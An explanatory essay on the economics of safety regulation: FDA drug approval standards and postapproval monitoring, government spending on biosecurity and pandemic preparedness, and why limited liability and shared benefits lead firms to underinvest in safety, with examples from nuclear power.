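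The two purposes are hard to separate in principle as well, since no drug strong enough to be useful is perfectly safe. George Larrick, who ran the FDA in the early 1960s, told Congress that the agency would have had to take insulin off the market if it had used a dictionary definition of safety. An FDA lawyer told Seidman in the 1970s that thalidomide would be on sale if it cured leukaemia. In 2006 the FDA approved it for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, with strict controls to keep pregnant women from taking it. An ineffective drug can also do harm without being toxic, if patients take it in place of one that works.

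### The cost of an approved drug

The $172.7 million excludes the cost of drugs that fail. Only about one in eight drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market, so the $7.1 million for phase 1 becomes about $57 million per approved drug. Adjusting every stage for failures raises the total to $515.8 million. Adding a return of 11% a year for investors, who wait years for their money, raises it to $879.3 million. That return accounts for about 41% of the final figure. Trials before approval make up 68% of the original total, 60.5% of the total adjusted for failures and 53% of the total that includes the return.

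Other estimates differ widely. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimates on the research spending that companies report to financial regulators and the number of months patients spend in trials. For 38 drugs approved in 2019, the estimated mean cost was $1.31 billion, including failures and the cost of capital, but the median was $708 million. Leaving out two drugs reduced the mean to $950 million. The best-known estimate, $2.8 billion, relies on confidential company figures that outsiders cannot check. The lack of outside checks matters because companies use high estimates to argue for high prices.

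Investors' payments into biotechnology startups are on record, so they can be used to check estimates of development costs. For startups that developed a biological drug on their own, *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* puts the median investment at $304 million including failures and $874 million including the cost of capital. The second figure is very close to Sertkaya and colleagues' last figure. A median of 82.9% of the investment came during the trial phase.

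Pivotal trials, which decide approval, cost much less than any of these totals. For 101 drugs approved from 2015 to 2017, the estimated median cost of the 225 pivotal trials was $19 million per trial, $48 million per drug and about $41,000 per patient. These estimates exclude the company's own costs of designing and supervising the trials. The number of patients, which ranged from four to more than 8,000, explained most of the variation in cost.

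### Fewer drugs after 1962

Peltzman made the most influential case that the 1962 law had gone too far. US companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To test whether the law caused the drop, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The model fitted the earlier ups and downs well and predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall to the law.

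Britain had no such requirement at first. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

Peltzman argued that the drugs missing from the market were not useless. If exaggerated claims had fooled doctors, sales of new drugs should have fallen as the truth came out, but before 1962 they mostly held up. According to Seidman's account of Peltzman's estimates, consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million from having fewer drugs and less information about them, plus about $50 million from weaker competition. Peltzman estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

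Some of Peltzman's own evidence points the other way. American Medical Association reviewers had doubts about 16 of the 80 drugs they evaluated from 1960–62 but only nine of 94 from 1964–70, counting drugs no better than a cheaper alternative as doubtful. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Peltzman dismissed it because the money wasted on doubtful drugs was small in both periods compared with the value of the good ones. His calculation left out safety, which he treated separately and, as Seidman notes, very speculatively.

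At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials said the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, a trend Peltzman's model already allowed for. They also said the number of truly important drugs had stayed steady for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that their criteria were subjective and that an unpublished version of their list showed a significant drop. Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly demanded the name of one valuable drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, had mentioned practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain. Within two years, doctors there found that practolol could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use.

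One bad example doesn't refute the claim that American approvals lagged. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared Britain and the United States drug by drug and concluded that Britain had gained more from earlier access than it had lost to side effects. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff told Seidman that one sceptical official had been able to block them. By 1974 Wardell thought the agency had improved markedly, and the head of its drug bureau withdrew the earlier denials of a lag.

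The FDA also has a stronger incentive to avoid approving a harmful drug than to avoid holding back a useful one. Its commissioner complained in the 1970s that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency had approved and none on its failure to approve one. Patients harmed by a drug can testify, but those who die without a drug that never reached the market usually don't know it could have saved them. The COVID-19 vaccines were an exception because people knew they were waiting for them. *Peltzman Revisited* calculates that the vaccines' accelerated approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

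### How strict a trial should be

Peltzman asked whether the whole system was worth its cost. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked how strong the evidence from a trial should be for a given disease, a narrower question with a more usable answer. By convention, a trial must be designed so that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, whether the disease is mild or fatal.

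Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in an earlier working paper with the same title, set out the calculation. A regulator can approve an ineffective drug with side effects, which does harm H₁ per patient, or reject an effective one, which does harm H₂. Suppose that half of all drugs tested work, and that the regulator approves a drug if the trial's test statistic is above z. The expected harm per patient after the trial is

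½ · H₁ · Φ(−z) + ½ · H₂ · Φ(z − D)

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and D is how far an effective drug shifts the statistic on average. A larger trial makes D larger. Raising z prevents some bad approvals and causes some bad rejections, and the two effects balance at

z\* = D/2 − ln(H₂/H₁) / D

Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate H₂ from the severity of the disease, measured as deaths plus years lived with disability, divided by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, on a scale where 1 is death. The same calculation for the side effects of medical treatment gives 0.07 for H₁. They choose the trial size at the same time, counting harm to participants and the delay for everyone waiting. For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes D about 2.83. Then z\* is 1.42 − 0.82, or about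 0.6, and an ineffective drug has roughly a 27% chance of passing (27.9% with unrounded inputs).

Suppose 1,000 drugs go through trials of this size, 500 of which work:

| Chance that an ineffective drug passes | Ineffective drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected | Harm, weighted by 0.07 and 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 13 | 96 | 69 |
| 27.9% | 139 | 6 | 14 |

The usual standard does about five times as much harm, because missing a drug that works hurts dying patients far more than trying one that fails. For prostate cancer, which scores only 0.05, the best threshold is 1.2%, stricter than the usual one. The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. In practice, the standard for deadly diseases can be even further from the best threshold, since the FDA has traditionally asked for two successful trials, and an ineffective drug has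 only a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both. But 45 of the 101 drugs from 2015 to 2017 needed only one trial.

The figure for pancreatic cancer is probably too high. The model counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm of rejecting an effective drug, as if the drug would cure everyone. Most new cancer drugs extend life by months. If the drug removed a tenth of the burden, the best threshold for a trial of the same size would be about 8%, still more than three times the usual standard.

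The model also assumes that companies would keep testing the same drugs. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) points out that a loose threshold would attract worse ones. If a trial costs $50 million and approval brings $1 billion in profit, a company that knows its drug is useless would expect $279 million from a 27.9% chance of passing. At 2.5% it would expect $25 million, less than the trial's cost, and would not run the trial. The paper recommends a threshold of about a quarter of the trial's cost divided by the profit from approval, or 1.25% in this example. A regulator that set the threshold by the severity of the disease alone could approve mostly useless drugs.

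### After approval

Even a strict trial can miss rare side effects. If 945 people, about half of those enrolled in phase 3, take the drug, there is a 39% chance that none of them will have a side effect that affects one in 1,000. Monitoring therefore has to continue once the drug is on sale, but by then the company is already earning money from it, and new evidence about side effects is more likely to reduce sales than to increase them.

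In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications. The agency had too few reviewers, and patients, especially people with AIDS, wanted faster approvals. In return for the fees the FDA accepted deadlines, and the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe at no more than about 56,000 years of life, even if the law was to blame for all of it.

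However, the FDA could spend the fees only on review. To collect them, it had to maintain its own spending on review, so when budgets were tight, other work suffered. In 2002 Congress let the FDA spend a limited amount of the fees on monitoring. In 2005 the FDA's drug safety office still had about $27 million, a quarter of the budget of the office that reviewed new drugs.

Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 patients published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had at least four times as many heart attacks as those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. The FDA could not order a new warning and had to negotiate one, which took until April 2002. Merck sold $2.5 billion worth of Vioxx in 2003. It withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial found that it doubled the risk of heart attacks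 and strokes.

David Graham, an FDA safety officer, estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, and that 30–40% of those people had died. The low ends of both ranges give about 26,000 deaths, a loss of $260 billion if each is valued at $10 million. Merck paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, less than 2% of that loss. Even if Graham's estimate was five times too high, the settlement would cover less than a tenth of the loss.

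In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order new warnings and to require safety studies after approval, with fines for companies that don't comply. It ended the limits on using fees for monitoring and added $225 million for drug safety over five years. It also told the agency to build a system, later named Sentinel, that searches the insurance and medical records of tens of millions of patients for side effects. Before that, the FDA had depended mainly on doctors and companies to report problems.

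Companies have been slow to finish the required studies. By late 2015, they had completed just over half of the 614 studies that the FDA requested in 2009 and 2010, and had not started a fifth of them. The delays matter most for accelerated approvals, in which the FDA accepts an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that the company confirms the benefit later. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* covered 32 accelerated approvals from 2009 to 2018, 19 of which had become regular approvals. The confirming trials had a median of 520 patients, three times as many as the trials that supported the original approvals. In 2022 government inspectors found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished trials, and about a third of these were past their planned completion date. Later that year Congress allowed the FDA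 to require that the confirming trial be under way before approval, while the company still has an incentive to start it.

In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees, nearly a fifth of the staff. The department said the cuts would spare drug reviewers, but they removed many people who supported the reviewers' work. The FDA approved 46 new drugs that year, compared with 50 in 2024 and 37 in 2022, so the cuts had no obvious effect on approvals. Damage to the monitoring of drugs already on sale would take longer to appear. Companies that pay for a review notice a missed deadline at once, but harm from a drug can take years to establish. Vioxx was on sale for more than five years before a trial that Merck had started for another purpose led to its withdrawal.

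## Biosecurity: spending left mostly to public budgets

A drug company pays for safety trials because it hopes to sell the drug. Protection against pandemics and biological attacks rarely earns such revenue. If a country detects and stops an outbreak early, people everywhere benefit whether or not they helped to pay, and nobody can tell who would have fallen ill. Private firms supply too little of this protection, so governments buy most of it.

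Biosecurity spending has three purposes. Laboratory safety stops pathogens from infecting researchers or escaping. Misuse prevention uses treaties, checks on laboratory staff and screening of synthetic DNA orders to make it harder to turn biology into a weapon. Pandemic preparedness includes disease surveillance, stockpiles, hospital capacity and vaccine factories, and it helps against an outbreak whatever its origin. Most of the money goes to preparedness and the medical research behind it.

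### A market with one customer

Even vaccines, which companies do sell, cost far less in a pandemic than they are worth. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40 a dose. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) cites an estimate that in early 2021 the capacity to make one more course of vaccine a year was worth $5,800 to society. A company that builds spare capacity may wait decades for a pandemic and then face political pressure to keep its price low. If it gets the same price however late it delivers, it also has little reason to hurry.

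The government is almost the only customer for treatments against an anthrax attack. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, which buys such treatments for the national stockpile. *Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax* explains that the Department of Homeland Security must first find that a biological agent threatens national security. The official list of threats therefore largely determines which products have a market.

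BioShield's first large contract, worth about $878 million, went to VaxGen, a small California company, for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The government would pay only on delivery. VaxGen missed its deadlines, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006. That month Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which shares the cost of development before there is a product to buy.

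### Surge and decline

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators, and five people died. The health department's biodefence budget rose from $294 million that year to about $4 billion by 2005, according to a White House chart, *HHS Biodefense Funding*.

*Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson 2013) adds up civilian biodefence funding across the federal government. The table leaves out BioShield because Congress provided its money in a few large sums that the agencies spent over many years. The last column adjusts for consumer price inflation.

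| Fiscal year | Budget at the time | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005, yearly average | $4.2 billion | $7.0 billion |
| 2006 | $5.8 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 2008 | $5.5 billion | $7.9 billion |
| 2010 | $5.7 billion | $8.1 billion |
| 2012 | $5.6 billion | $7.6 billion |
| 2013 (estimate) | $5.9 billion | $7.9 billion |

The budget was roughly stable in nominal terms after 2006, but by 2012 inflation had reduced its value by 16%. State and local health departments lost much more of their preparedness funding. For 2014 the White House proposed $658 million for them, 30% less than in 2002, or 47% less after inflation.

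These totals depend heavily on what counts as biodefence. In the 2014 request, 88% of the money was for programmes that also had other purposes, such as basic research on infectious disease. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation used a wider definition and counted nearly $50 billion from 2001 to 2008, compared with Sell and Watson's $41 billion. Later counts cover the broader category of "health security", so they are not part of the same series.

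Funding surged again in December 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, when Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency money, about as much as a normal year's funding for civilian biodefence. When the Zika virus spread in 2016, the White House asked for $1.9 billion in February, and Congress approved $1.1 billion in September. In the meantime, officials used more than $500 million left over from Ebola. By early 2018, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was preparing to scale back its work on preventing outbreaks in 39 of 49 countries because the Ebola money was running out.

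The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security reported in *President's proposed FY2018 budget includes largest cut to health security programs* that overall health security funding had fallen by roughly $1 billion since 2010. For 2019, the last full budget year before COVID-19, the White House requested $13.6 billion, a further cut of 4%, according to the centre's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018).

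The US government spent roughly $18 billion on Operation Warp Speed, its programme to develop and buy COVID-19 vaccines. In 2022 President Biden asked for $88 billion over five years to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress did not provide it. In 2023 Congress took back about $27 billion in unspent COVID-19 money as part of a deal on the national debt.

### A treaty with four staff

International spending is much smaller. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has 189 member states but no organisation to carry it out. It has only a support unit in Geneva, which members enlarged from three to four people in 2022, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). When the unit had three staff, it cost less than $1 million a year. By comparison, the organisation that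 enforces the chemical weapons treaty had a 2017 budget of about $77 million and more than 450 posts, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017).

The gap partly reflects different jobs. Chemical weapons inspectors visit factories and check that countries destroy their stockpiles, while the biological treaty provides for no inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to add them, arguing that inspections would miss cheaters and expose commercial and military secrets. Members are instead supposed to report each year on their own laboratories and vaccine plants, but many do not. The European Union has given over €14 million since 2006, mostly for training and similar work in developing countries, according to UNODA's *European Union support to the Biological Weapons Convention*. Averaged over that period, the EU's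 yearly contribution is close to the unit's annual cost.

Biological weapons have not become widespread in the past half-century, and CBW Events (2026) gives the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) much of the credit. Countries may also have avoided the weapons because they are hard to control once released. Members have been negotiating ways to strengthen the treaty since 2023. In August 2026 they still had much to do before a December deadline, according to CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

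The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, helps poorer countries pay for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. The World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in 2022 that pandemic preparedness required another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. Donors first pledged about $2 billion. In 2024 the fund sought another $2 billion, and donors pledged nearly $1 billion. Spread over five years, the pledges come to about $600 million a year, or 6% of the estimated need.

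### What pandemics cost and what preparation saves

Glennerster and colleagues estimated how much the world should expect to lose to future pandemics. They took the relative frequency of large and small epidemics from records going back to 1600 and the overall frequency from the most recent 20 years of data. Together these imply about a 1% chance each year of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19. They valued each death at $1.3 million, a worldwide average well below the US figure, and added lost economic output and the future earnings that children lose when schools close.

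The expected loss is equivalent to $712 billion every year, and deaths account for 73% of it. This long-run figure allows for rising incomes, and the expected loss in the first year is about $430 billion.

The estimate is rough, partly because the link between deaths and lost output comes from only five epidemics. It also depends on how bad the worst pandemic could be, which Glennerster and colleagues capped at the highest estimate for the 1918 flu. Without the cap, the yearly loss doubles to about $1.5 trillion. Keeping the cap but assuming a pandemic is half as likely reduces the loss to $356 billion, which is still far more than anyone spends on preparedness.

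They then asked whether building vaccine factories in advance would be worth the cost. In their plan, the world spends $60 billion on enough capacity to make 24 billion courses a year, and about $5 billion a year to maintain it. Together with the capacity that companies could add during a pandemic, this would be enough to vaccinate 70% of the world's population within six months, about seven months sooner than without the plan.

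The calculation runs until the next pandemic at least half as severe as COVID-19. The chance of one is about 1.54% a year, and money loses 4% of its value for each year of delay. A dollar spent when that pandemic arrives is therefore worth 0.0154 / (0.04 + 0.0154), or about 28 cents, today. A dollar spent every year until then is worth 1 / (0.04 + 0.0154), or about $18, today.

| Present value, in billions of dollars | With advance capacity | Without it |
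|---|---|---|
| Building the capacity | 60 | 0 |
| Maintaining it ($4.8 billion × 18) | 87 | 0 |
| Rent from companies that use it between pandemics (70% of the above) | −103 | 0 |
| Building more during the pandemic ($22 billion or $53 billion × 0.28) | 6 | 15 |
| **Total cost** | **50** | **15** |
| Harm avoided | 785 | 246 |
| **Net benefit** | **735** | **231** |

Advance capacity costs $35 billion more and avoids $539 billion more harm, a net gain of $504 billion. The rent is the weakest part of the calculation. The world uses several billion doses of vaccine a year outside a pandemic, and the plan would add capacity for 48 billion, so companies would be unlikely to rent most of it. Even with no rent, the extra cost would be about $138 billion and the net gain about $400 billion. Glennerster and colleagues found that advance capacity would stop being worthwhile only if the chance of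 a pandemic were about 20 times lower.

### The most extreme risks

Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered whether the chance of preventing human extinction makes biosecurity spending worthwhile. They assumed bringing health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards would cost $250 billion over a century. They estimated the cost per life-year saved as C / (N × L × R), where C is that cost, N the number of events expected in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the fraction of the risk that the spending removes.

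For an attack that kills 10,000 people, they took N to be 1, L to be 500,000 life-years and R to be 20%. Each life-year then costs $2.5 million, which is very poor value. For extinction they assumed that the programme would remove only 1% of the risk, but L becomes 10¹⁶ life-years, because they counted everyone who might live over the next 1.6 million years. They used three rough estimates of the risk:

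| Source of the estimate | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year, counting all future generations | Cost with future years discounted at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
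| Trends in past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

If future generations are counted in full, the programme looks very cost-effective on every estimate. With discounting, it costs less than the $100,000 per life-year that rich countries often accept in health care only on the survey estimate. That survey polled people at a conference on catastrophic risks, who probably worry about such risks more than most people do. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their figures first guesses, and the 1% reduction is also a guess.

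However, the case for the programme does not depend on the risk of extinction. Their calculation covers only deliberate attacks and extinction, not ordinary natural pandemics, although they cite a World Bank estimate that better health systems would prevent at least 20% of them. The programme would cost an average of $2.5 billion a year, and it would save about $7 billion a year if it prevented just 1% of the pandemic losses that Glennerster and colleagues expect.

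### Why governments wait for the disaster

Glennerster and colleagues calculated that the United States would gain $61 billion by building advance capacity for its own population, even if no other country did the same. Brazil would gain $15 billion. Governments may spend little partly because each hopes others will pay, but by these estimates they are also passing up benefits to their own citizens. One possible reason is that voters don't reward them for preparing.

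Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They combined data on election results, federal disaster spending and disaster damage in more than 3,000 counties, covering the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and controlled for nationwide changes, the amount of damage and the previous vote.

When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. On average, every $27,000 of relief brought in one vote. Neither spending on preparedness, such as flood control, nor relief that went to local governments, for example to clear debris, had a detectable effect on the vote. Voters therefore seem to have rewarded payments to individuals rather than relief in general. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05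 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Preparedness was a much better investment. A 1% increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, was associated with a 0.105% reduction in damage, about $49 million, over the next four-year election cycle. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7 of damage in one cycle. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $15 of damage in total, after allowing for interest and for the gradual deterioration of flood defences and other projects.

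The $15 figure is not based on any disease data, and the margin of error in the damage estimate alone implies a range from about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project may be worth less.

In 2022, however, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that voters care about preparedness as much as relief and that legislators underestimate this support, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. This and the earlier finding could both be true, because people may support preparedness when asked but not notice it when they vote. Politicians who want to be re-elected would respond to how people vote.

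The US response to COVID-19 fits the pattern. The government sent more than $800 billion directly to households, and in 2020 the Treasury printed President Trump's name on the paper cheques. These payments were about nine times the amount President Biden later sought for preparedness and failed to get.

### Laboratory safety

Laboratory safety rarely has its own budget line because it is part of the cost of building and running each laboratory. Biosafety levels, the graded requirements that US laboratories follow, largely determine that cost. Anthropic later modelled its AI safety levels on them.

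| Level | What researchers handle | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes not known to make healthy adults ill | Basic training and hygiene, ordinary benches |
| 2 | Agents that pose a moderate danger to staff | Limited access, enclosed cabinets for work that could create splashes or airborne droplets |
| 3 | Agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward, all open work in cabinets |
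| 4 | Agents that are often fatal and usually have no vaccine or treatment | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, an isolated zone, filtered exhaust air |

As with aircraft software, the cost depends on who chooses the biosafety level. The institution's own biosafety committee usually chooses it based on what scientists know about the agent, but they may know little about one that researchers have modified. The levels come from a guidance manual that becomes binding mainly when a laboratory accepts federal money or handles a pathogen on an official list of the most dangerous.

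The surge in biodefence money after 2001 paid for many more high-containment laboratories (levels 3 and 4). *Emerging Infectious Diseases* lists two national and nine regional laboratories among one federal institute's new projects. The number of level 3 laboratories registered to handle listed pathogens rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that no single agency was responsible for all high-containment laboratories or knew how many there were. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture oversee work with listed pathogens, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets conditions for its grants, but a private laboratory may fall outside both systems. In December 2022 a local building-code officer in Reedley, California, discovered an unlicensed private laboratory after noticing a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse.

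This expansion means biodefence spending can add to the hazard as well as reduce it. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though an expert panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. In 2014 staff at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta sent colleagues anthrax samples they had failed to kill, which may have exposed about 80 employees.

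Accidents with pathogens that can spread widely are a much larger concern. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a 2015 risk assessment that put the yearly chance of US research on such pathogens accidentally causing a pandemic between 0.002% and 0.1%. If that pandemic reduced world output by about $13.8 trillion, as COVID-19 did, the expected loss would be between about $280 million and $14 billion a year. This range is too wide to set a budget, but laboratories have too little reason to prevent such accidents because they would pay almost none of the loss.

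### Rules and cuts since 2025

The US government has tightened and relaxed its rules on risky pathogen research several times. In 2014 it stopped funding some experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the funding ban with case-by-case review. A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but President Trump signed an order to replace it the day before.

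The order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or do more harm, until a new policy was ready. The policy was due within 120 days, and new rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA were due within 90. Neither was ready on time. In July 2025 the NIH suspended dozens of projects, and researchers, like nuclear utilities in the 1970s, did not know what standard they would have to meet. The order also called for a plan to oversee research without federal funding, which the earlier rules had mostly left out.

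The federal government cut preparedness funding over the same period. In March 2025 the health department cancelled about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants to state and local health departments and other groups, though a federal judge blocked the cuts in the states that sued. In May the department cancelled Moderna's contract to develop a bird flu vaccine. In August it began winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and that the money would go to other technologies.

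Glennerster and colleagues recommended keeping several technologies available because nobody knows which will work against the next virus. But they assigned a third of their proposed capacity to mRNA, which seems easiest to switch quickly to a new disease. They warned in 2023 that companies were already closing or converting mRNA plants.

The United States also left the WHO in January 2026. The WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, to $4.2 billion. Glennerster and colleagues expect pandemics to cause about that much in losses every two days, on average.

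## Why firms under-invest: limited liability, shared benefits and competition

Private firms spend too little on safety for three main reasons. The first is limited liability. A laboratory that accidentally started a pandemic could pay for almost none of the harm, and many firms in hazardous industries could pay for only part of the harm they might cause. The second is that safety research also helps rivals who did not pay for it. The third is that a firm that takes its time may lose the market to a faster rival.

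### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it could cause more harm than it can pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, imagines someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person can lose at most $30,000 in a lawsuit, so the other $70,000 of harm gives them no further financial reason to be careful. The same applies to an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a reactor that could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility may spend too little on safety, and may also build a reactor that is not worth its risk to society.

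The basic model of safety spending gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Suppose again that a technology has a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident, and that every $20 million of yearly spending removes about 63% of the remaining risk. If courts can collect at most A from the firm, it chooses its spending s to minimise

s + p₀ · A · exp(−ks)

It therefore spends ln(k · p₀ · A) / k, or nothing if k · p₀ · A is below 1.

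| Most the firm could pay | What it spends per year | Yearly chance of accident | Spending plus expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0 | 1% | $100 million |
| $3 billion | $8 million | 0.67% | $75 million |
| $5 billion | $18 million | 0.4% | $58 million |
| $10 billion (the full loss) | $32 million | 0.2% | $52 million |

If the firm can pay only $1 billion, it spends nothing on safety, because the first dollar prevents $5 of harm but saves the firm only 50 cents. In this example, safety spending pays only for a firm that stands to lose more than $2 billion. A firm that can pay $3 billion would spend the same $8 million even if the accident cost $100 billion, although the best amount for society would then be $78 million. Once the possible harm exceeds what the firm can pay, further increases in that harm don't lead it to spend more.

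Legal caps on liability have the same effect as limited assets, and how much they reduce safety depends largely on the type of precaution (Dari Mattiacci 2003). A firm that can pay at most $1 billion gains from making an accident less likely, but not from halving the damage from $10 billion to $5 billion, because it would go bankrupt either way. Containment buildings and evacuation plans mainly limit the damage, so such a firm has especially little reason to pay for them.

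Bankruptcy can cost a firm's owners their future profits as well as the assets the firm holds today. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that includes this loss. In this model, a firm whose main threat is a lawsuit may be as careful as society would want, or more careful. But a firm that is more likely to fail because of poor sales cuts safety even further than Shavell's model predicts, since spending on safety makes bankruptcy more likely. This fits the evidence that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, although that evidence has other explanations too.

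Some of the best evidence for the judgment-proof problem comes from oil and gas. Texas began requiring producers to post bonds or similar guarantees, which made it harder for them to escape the cost of environmental damage through bankruptcy. Judson Boomhower, whose 2019 study Trout cites, found that small producers' environmental records improved substantially. Much of their production moved to larger companies with better records.

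Courts can reduce the problem by making firms pay only if they were negligent. Suppose a court considers $32 million a year to be proper care. A firm that spends this much owes nothing even if an accident happens, so in the example any firm that could pay more than about $3.7 billion, little more than a third of the loss, would do better to comply. A firm that could pay only that much would spend just $12 million a year on care if it were liable for every accident, however careful it had been. But the court has to know how much care is enough, which is difficult for a new technology.

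### The Price-Anderson Act

US law limits what nuclear operators owe after an accident. In 1957 insurers would cover a reactor for only about $60 million, less than 1% of the damage that government researchers thought possible. Companies were unwilling to build reactors with so little insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped the combined liability of all parties at $560 million per accident.

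The industry has since replaced the government's share with its own money. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all US reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor, paid in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to provide more. In 2024 Congress extended the act to the end of 2065.

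The arrangement should get money to victims quickly, but a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). The $16 billion is about a tenth of what the Japanese government expects the Fukushima accident to cost, though that estimate includes dismantling the plant.

The shared layer also gives operators little financial reward for being careful, because the owner of the reactor that failed pays no more per reactor than anyone else. That owner's share is far below the $2 billion at which the firm in the example begins to spend. An operator's main financial reason to prevent a meltdown is therefore to avoid losing the reactor and its future revenue. The shared bill does give operators a reason to watch one another, which they do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

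Economists estimate the subsidy in the act by calculating what operators would have to pay for full cover. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year per reactor under the rules at the time. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes revised their method in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. The estimates differ so much because they depend on the chance of an accident that costs more than the cap, and the United States has never had one.

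The lowest estimate measures the risk that remains at reactors that already have the protection regulators demanded. Even if it is right, it does not show that operators would spend enough on safety if left alone. Supporters of the act make a similar point when they argue that it hardly matters that operators could not pay for a disaster, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides how safe a plant must be.

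This reply is fairly convincing for the United States, because regulators there have often required more safety than operators would have chosen, and perhaps more than was worth the cost. But Shavell cautions that regulation works only as well as the regulator's rules, and that it does not make a firm pay for the risk that remains, so the firm may still build a plant that society would be better off without.

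Removing the legal cap on liability is not enough to make firms invest adequately in safety. Japanese law makes nuclear operators liable without limit, yet TEPCO put off protecting Fukushima against a large tsunami. The company could not have paid for the accident from its own assets, and the government had to support it financially and took control of it in 2012. Firms that expect such a rescue have even less reason to be careful.

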